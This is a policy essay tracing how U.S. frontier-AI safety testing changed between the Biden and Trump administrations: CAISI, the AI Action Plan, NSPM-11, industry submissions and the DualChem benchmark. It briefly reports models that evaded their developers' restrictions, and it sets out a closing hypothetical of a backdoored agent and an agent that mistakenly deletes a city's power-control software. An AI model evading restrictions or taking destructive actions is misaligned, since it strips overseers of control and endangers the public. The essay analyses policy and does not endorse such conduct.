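**In November 2024** the company can go to a single office for both subjects. The classified programs aren't due yet, so the institute's unclassified tests may be the only ones available. Contacting the institute is voluntary, but a very large model would fall under the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 order. The institute's findings will go to Trump in a yearly report due in July 2025.

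By August 2025, the reporting requirement for companies was gone. The Commerce office had been renamed CAISI, and the AI Action Plan called for it to lead evaluations, but the detailed instructions still came from Biden's memorandum. If the NSA tested a company's model, it was still supposed to send the results to CAISI within 30 days. CAISI was supposed to include its findings in the next yearly report, due in July 2026, but Trump canceled that duty a month before the report was due.

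**In late November 2026** the company has two options. It can make a voluntary agreement with CAISSI that covers both subjects. It can also ask whether the model's hacking ability passes the secret threshold in Trump's June order. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. Using all 30 days would leave those partners only 12 days of the original six weeks to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The agencies may share their cyber assessment as they see fit.

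The company is free to refuse testing on all three dates, though by late 2026 it knows that the government has taken a competitor's models off the market. If its model were good at biology but poor at hacking, the June order would not cover it, and the only published route to a government test would be a voluntary agreement with CAISSI.

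## Whether the security label protected the work or narrowed it

Biden and Trump both treated tests for dangerous AI abilities as a national security issue. Some analysts believe this helped the tests survive the change of president. Critics believe it preserved tests for weapons and cyberattacks at the expense of work on other risks. Others think Trump's policy became cautious only in June 2026.

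### National security as common ground

Shaw based his January 2025 forecast on the idea that national security policy usually changes little from one administration to the next. He wrote on the Institute for Law & AI's website but gave only his own opinion. Trump's first term offered some support. In a 2019 executive order, Trump described worries about AI safety as a barrier to adoption and told the standards agency, NIST, to plan for standards to help make systems trustworthy. In a 2020 order, he called for the AI that agencies use outside national security to be safe, secure and accountable. Biden's memorandum contains a similar argument, that safety standards speed adoption.

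Shaw also saw pressure in the other direction. Some conservatives thought Biden's officials had pursued safety to prevent harm rather than to encourage adoption. Others suspected that large technology companies would use safety rules to hold back smaller competitors.

Shaw's forecast held up well for more than a year. Trump's advisers left out the provisions on bias, as he had expected, and kept voluntary tests. A prediction is usually better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. But Shaw said the tests might survive both because they concerned national security and because they placed no duties on companies, and we can't tell from the outcome which reason mattered. He also allowed for a full repeal, so few outcomes would have proved him wrong.

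Two research groups welcomed the Plan when it came out. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, liked its passages on testing, responding to AI incidents and research into how AI models work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan nonprofit, was pleased that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously". IAPS was partly praising the adoption of its own advice. IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* lists CAISI-led evaluations among the priorities the group had recommended. IAPS had sent its proposals to the White House in March, in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025).

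These analysts were mostly judging security policy, and they had a good case there. FedScoop also wrote that the testing office's main role "appears to be more or less the same" after Lutnick renamed it. None of this shows that Biden's wider safety agenda survived.

### What critics say was lost

Writing the day after Lutnick's announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a commitment to AI standards with a new emphasis on "secure innovation" instead of safety. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised in one statement both to free innovators from standards and to hold AI systems to national security standards. By July, Carvao (2025) was harsher, describing a choice between two visions, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability and the other with speed and competitiveness "above all".

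Later events support him on accountability, since the office stopped publishing its research for long periods. They also support him on long-term risk, to the extent that Trump's advisers omitted models that act on their own from their list of dangers. But "above all" is too strong, because CAISI kept testing American models and signed agreements with three more developers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had a different complaint about NSPM-11, which Trump issued to replace the memorandum. Biden's officials had published a framework that prohibited some uses of AI in national security work, required extra scrutiny for others, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Trump told agencies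 to respect constitutional rights and privacy law but gave them little guidance on how. EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because many of these protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

EPIC was writing about the government's own use of AI, not tests of companies' models, but its example is still relevant to the security label. Biden's limits on government use were part of national security policy, but that label did not protect them from Trump, who removed them in a national security memorandum.

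The security label did not make the omissions necessary either. Biden's memorandum was also a security directive, and it addressed accidents, autonomous models and civil rights. Trump's advisers worked with a narrower idea of security in 2025. Officials can define security broadly enough to include disasters that an AI system causes without an enemy's involvement, and they began to do so in the October 2026 practices on AI agents that ExecutiveGov reported.

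### Did policy turn cautious only in 2026?

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) argues that Trump first gave technology companies a fairly free hand, then adopted a "more cautious, custodial stance" in two directives in June 2026. He attributes the change to the dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, models that had evaded their developers' restrictions, and the hacking ability of Mythos, which experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to match soon.

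This is a good account of why Trump acted on cyber risk when he did, but it is less convincing about the period before. Klare writes that Trump's January 2025 order required officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, but the order required them to review those measures and change the ones that conflicted with the new policy. He quotes the Plan on the race with China and on removing regulations, but doesn't mention its recommendations on testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, before either directive.

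In June 2026, Trump also cancelled Biden's published instructions to test for dangers from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Policy became more cautious about hacking but, at least on paper, less cautious about those weapons. The testing requirement that Klare quotes from NSPM-11 covers the government's own AI systems.

Fudan University researchers describe a steadier policy that combines a light burden on industry with strong intervention on security. They say Trump first dismantled Biden's rules, then steered computing power and research toward national goals, and in 2026 began to intervene in how companies release and sell their models. This explanation fits the record better than a sudden change of mind, and it also shows how Trump's officials could oppose regulation and support testing at the same time.

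### The comparison favors continuity

Comparing the memorandum with the Plan makes the two presidents' AI policies look more alike than they were, because it leaves out most of what Trump cancelled. Biden had put most of his wider AI agenda in Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on his first day. Shaw noted that the memorandum was narrower than some of Biden's other AI documents and focused on strategic consequences for national security.

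The result changes if the comparison begins with Biden's 2023 order. That order named three dangerous abilities. The AI Action Plan kept help with weapons and help with cyberattacks on its list for frontier models but left out evasion of human control. It also did not restore the order's requirement that companies report on their largest models.

Looking at separate policies helps to show what the security label can explain.

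| Part of Biden's policy | Presented as a security matter? | Duty on AI companies? | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for cyber, chemical and biological danger | Yes | No | Continued |
| Companies' reports on their largest models | Yes | Yes | Ended in January 2025 |
| Tests of models acting on their own | Yes | No | Left out of the Plan's list |
| Tests for bias and risks to privacy | Not mainly | No | Left out of the Plan's list |
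| Limits on the government's use of AI for national security | Yes | No | Apparently ended in June 2026 |
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | No, but conditions on federally funded research | Tougher conditions set out in the Plan in July 2025; detailed policy issued in November 2026 |

The reporting requirement is the most useful case because it shows that a security purpose was not enough to save a duty on AI companies. The requirement concerned the same dangers as the voluntary tests, and Biden had based it on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, but Trump still ended it. He may have done so only because it was part of an unpopular order that the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal, but he could have reissued it separately and did not.

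The removal of tests for bias gives some support to the opposite conclusion. Bias tests and weapons tests were both voluntary, and Biden gave them to the same office, so the security label may explain why only the weapons tests stayed on the list. However, conservatives objected to the bias work itself and might have removed it from a security program as readily as from any other. EPIC's example suggests that they would have.

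Tests of how models act on their own served a security purpose and placed no burden on unwilling companies, yet Trump's advisers left them out, perhaps because Lutnick preferred to focus on "demonstrable" risks. In the case of DNA screening, Trump's officials were willing to accept binding conditions that applied to researchers with federal grants rather than to AI developers. Across these six policies, the absence of a burden on AI companies seems to have mattered at least as much as the security label, though a different selection of policies might give a different picture.

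### What the developers asked for

AI companies had asked the White House to keep the tests. The White House invited comments on the Plan in February 2025, and companies, research groups and news organizations replied by mid-March, according to a roundup by Just Security.

Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's agreements with companies. It also wanted the government to have classified computing facilities for testing. It based its case partly on evidence that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support some parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic said it had confirmed this finding in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

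Anthropic's other argument concerned DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. The company's early tests suggested that R1 lacked dangerous abilities, but it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intentions were clearly malicious. A more capable successor with equally weak safeguards would be a serious problem, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to identify such a model quickly.

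OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would have a single point of contact in government and receive classified information about threats. The government would evaluate foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In return, OpenAI wanted relief from state laws, pointing to 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

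Lutnick's directive came less than three months later and closely resembles this proposal. He kept Biden's single point of contact and added the evaluation of foreign models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his phrase "malign foreign influence", which is very close to OpenAI's. The similarities may reflect OpenAI's influence, but Lutnick and OpenAI were both reacting to DeepSeek, and officials had used similar language about Chinese technology for years.

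Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) shows that a company could dislike regulation and still want tests. Google complained that AI policy had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", but it thought it "particularly valuable" for the government to evaluate frontier models in fields where officials have special knowledge, such as cyber threats and weapons. It also had a commercial reason, because it wanted other countries to accept tests by a developer's home government so that a company could "test once" and sell everywhere. A respected American testing office would make this easier.

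The Frontier Model Forum's members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Response* (2025) cited the national security memoranda and asked the government to continue coordinating its security agencies in line with them, and to create test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. The forum said it worked mainly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The list of dangers that survived under Trump was therefore close to the industry's own. Anthropic did ask for a study of how to keep control of highly autonomous models, but this was a small item in a long submission.

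The companies did not get everything they wanted. Google asked the administration to keep the existing rules on how national security agencies use AI, and Anthropic recommended building on Biden's framework for such uses. Trump replaced the memorandum without providing an equivalent. Anthropic said that many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, but that it would have liked more on requiring developers to report publicly on their safety tests. Industry support may help explain why voluntary testing continued, but it did not save a policy that Google and Anthropic had defended and Trump's officials disliked.

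### Agreements, staff and China

The institute's existing agreements probably helped as well. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to testing before Trump took office, so officials would have had to end a working arrangement to stop it. A partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, also lasted. The institute announced it in February 2025, and the partnership produced its first benchmark more than a year and a half later, after the institute had changed its name twice.

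The benchmark, DualChem, contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67 percent. Models answered most questions even when they identified a possible danger. A partnership from the first weeks of Trump's term thus gave the government a new way to measure chemical risk, which the Plan covers only briefly.

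Staff may have mattered for a similar reason. People who know how to test models are scarce, and it was easier for Lutnick to rename the existing team than to find another. But agreements and staff explain only why the work continued, not why it grew. CAISI renegotiated its two original agreements and added three more in 2026, so by then senior officials must have wanted the tests or at least accepted them.

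Competition with China gave officials a reason to want more testing. DeepSeek released R1 in the month Trump took office, and OpenAI used it to argue that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Officials tested American models as well as Chinese ones, which suggests that China wasn't their only reason. It could still have been the main one, because Trump's advisers justified tests of American models as a preview of what adversaries would soon have.

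Several kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations from the effect of the label:

- **The 2025 review of Biden's national security memoranda.** The recommendations would show whether officials chose to keep the AI memorandum for its security work or just took no decision.
- **The original and renegotiated company agreements.** If tests for bias or autonomy disappeared between the two versions, the negotiating records might show whether the government or the companies had asked for the change.
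- **Drafts of Lutnick's directive.** These could show whether the institute's staff, White House advisers or companies had supplied its main ideas.
- **The dates of tests in 2025.** If the institute kept testing at the same pace before and after June, existing agreements and staff probably explain more than the new name. A pause that ended with Lutnick's announcement would suggest that the security label had restored political support.

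None of these records appears to be public. The test dates would probably be the least sensitive to release, since they need not reveal what the testers found.

### The argument for light rules and targeted tests

The strongest argument for the administration's approach is that the American lead in AI abilities is short, despite far greater investment. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure. But CAISI's 2026 reports found two leading Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind American ones. A law that delayed every American release by six months could use up most of that lead. The dangerous abilities would still arrive in Chinese models, whose developers American officials can't question before release.

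Early rules also have to rely on forecasts. AI changes faster than Congress can legislate, and a rule written for last year's models may burden harmless products and fail to cover a new danger. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Trump said when he presented the Plan, "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart". Tests can supply evidence for smarter rules, and officials can change a test in weeks.

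Badly designed rules would hurt small companies most. Google or OpenAI can pay for lawyers and outside evaluators, but a start-up that can't may have to give up a product. Compulsory safety rules could then protect the largest developers from competition, as the conservatives in Shaw's account feared.

Voluntary tests also encourage openness, because a developer that expects a penalty for what testers find has a reason to show them as little as possible. A developer that trusts the testers may give them a version of its model without safeguards, from which they can learn far more. The government can then concentrate on a few severe dangers that it knows more about than the companies do, and leave other problems to customers, courts and existing law.

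This voluntary approach is reasonable as long as developers cooperate when it matters, but a company has the strongest reason to refuse a test when its model may be dangerous and a competitor is about to release a similar one. Egan and colleagues, who call the Plan a solid blueprint, expect voluntary sharing to become insufficient as openness costs companies more, so they want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary methods fail. They also point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades, and that an AI disaster could do the same to American AI. In its submission, Anthropic similarly favored required tests if evidence showed critical risks to national security, and wanted the government to first build the ability to gather that evidence.

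However, the case for light rules does little to justify the omissions. Adding checks for autonomy to a voluntary test places no burden on a company that declines the test, and only a modest one on a company that has already given testers its model. Publishing the main results need not delay a release either.

### Secret knowledge, political support and their price

Working under a security label has practical benefits. The Frontier Model Forum said the government's expertise and intelligence on weapons do "not exist outside of government". Security agencies can use that knowledge to test models and pass warnings to companies whose staff have clearances.

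The label also gives politicians in both parties a reason to support testing. A Republican who distrusts talk of AI safety can defend the same tests as a way to stay ahead of China, as Senator Budd did when he asked for CAISI's reports to resume. This support has helped CAISI itself less, because the White House still removed one of its directors within days and reportedly stopped its publications. Calling the work national security also strengthened the NSA's claim to run part of it.

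The security label's greatest drawback is secrecy. CBS News reported that the framework for Trump's cyber tests was still unpublished in September 2026, and NSPM-11 has a classified annex. Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles with dummies inside, share the data with the public and set national standards. Publishing AI test results can be more dangerous than publishing crash data, because a detailed report on a model's knowledge of pathogens might help someone make one. But officials could publish overall scores without the questions, much as CAISI did for Chinese models.

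Security powers can also discourage the cooperation that voluntary testing depends on. During the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", using legal powers intended mainly for foreign or hostile suppliers. A federal court blocked the designation, according to the Fudan researchers. Another developer might now wonder how the government would use what it learned from a test if they later had a dispute.

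The label may also lead testers to look mainly for dangers that involve an enemy. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the renamed office evaluates AI abilities "that may pose risks to national security". That could include accidents, but Lutnick's examples are weapons, cyberattacks and foreign influence. Suppose two AI agents each cut off a city's power by deleting the software that controls it, one because a foreign developer planted a backdoor and the other because it made a mistake during a routine repair. The office has a published duty to look for the backdoor, but it has so far offered developers only voluntary advice about such mistakes.
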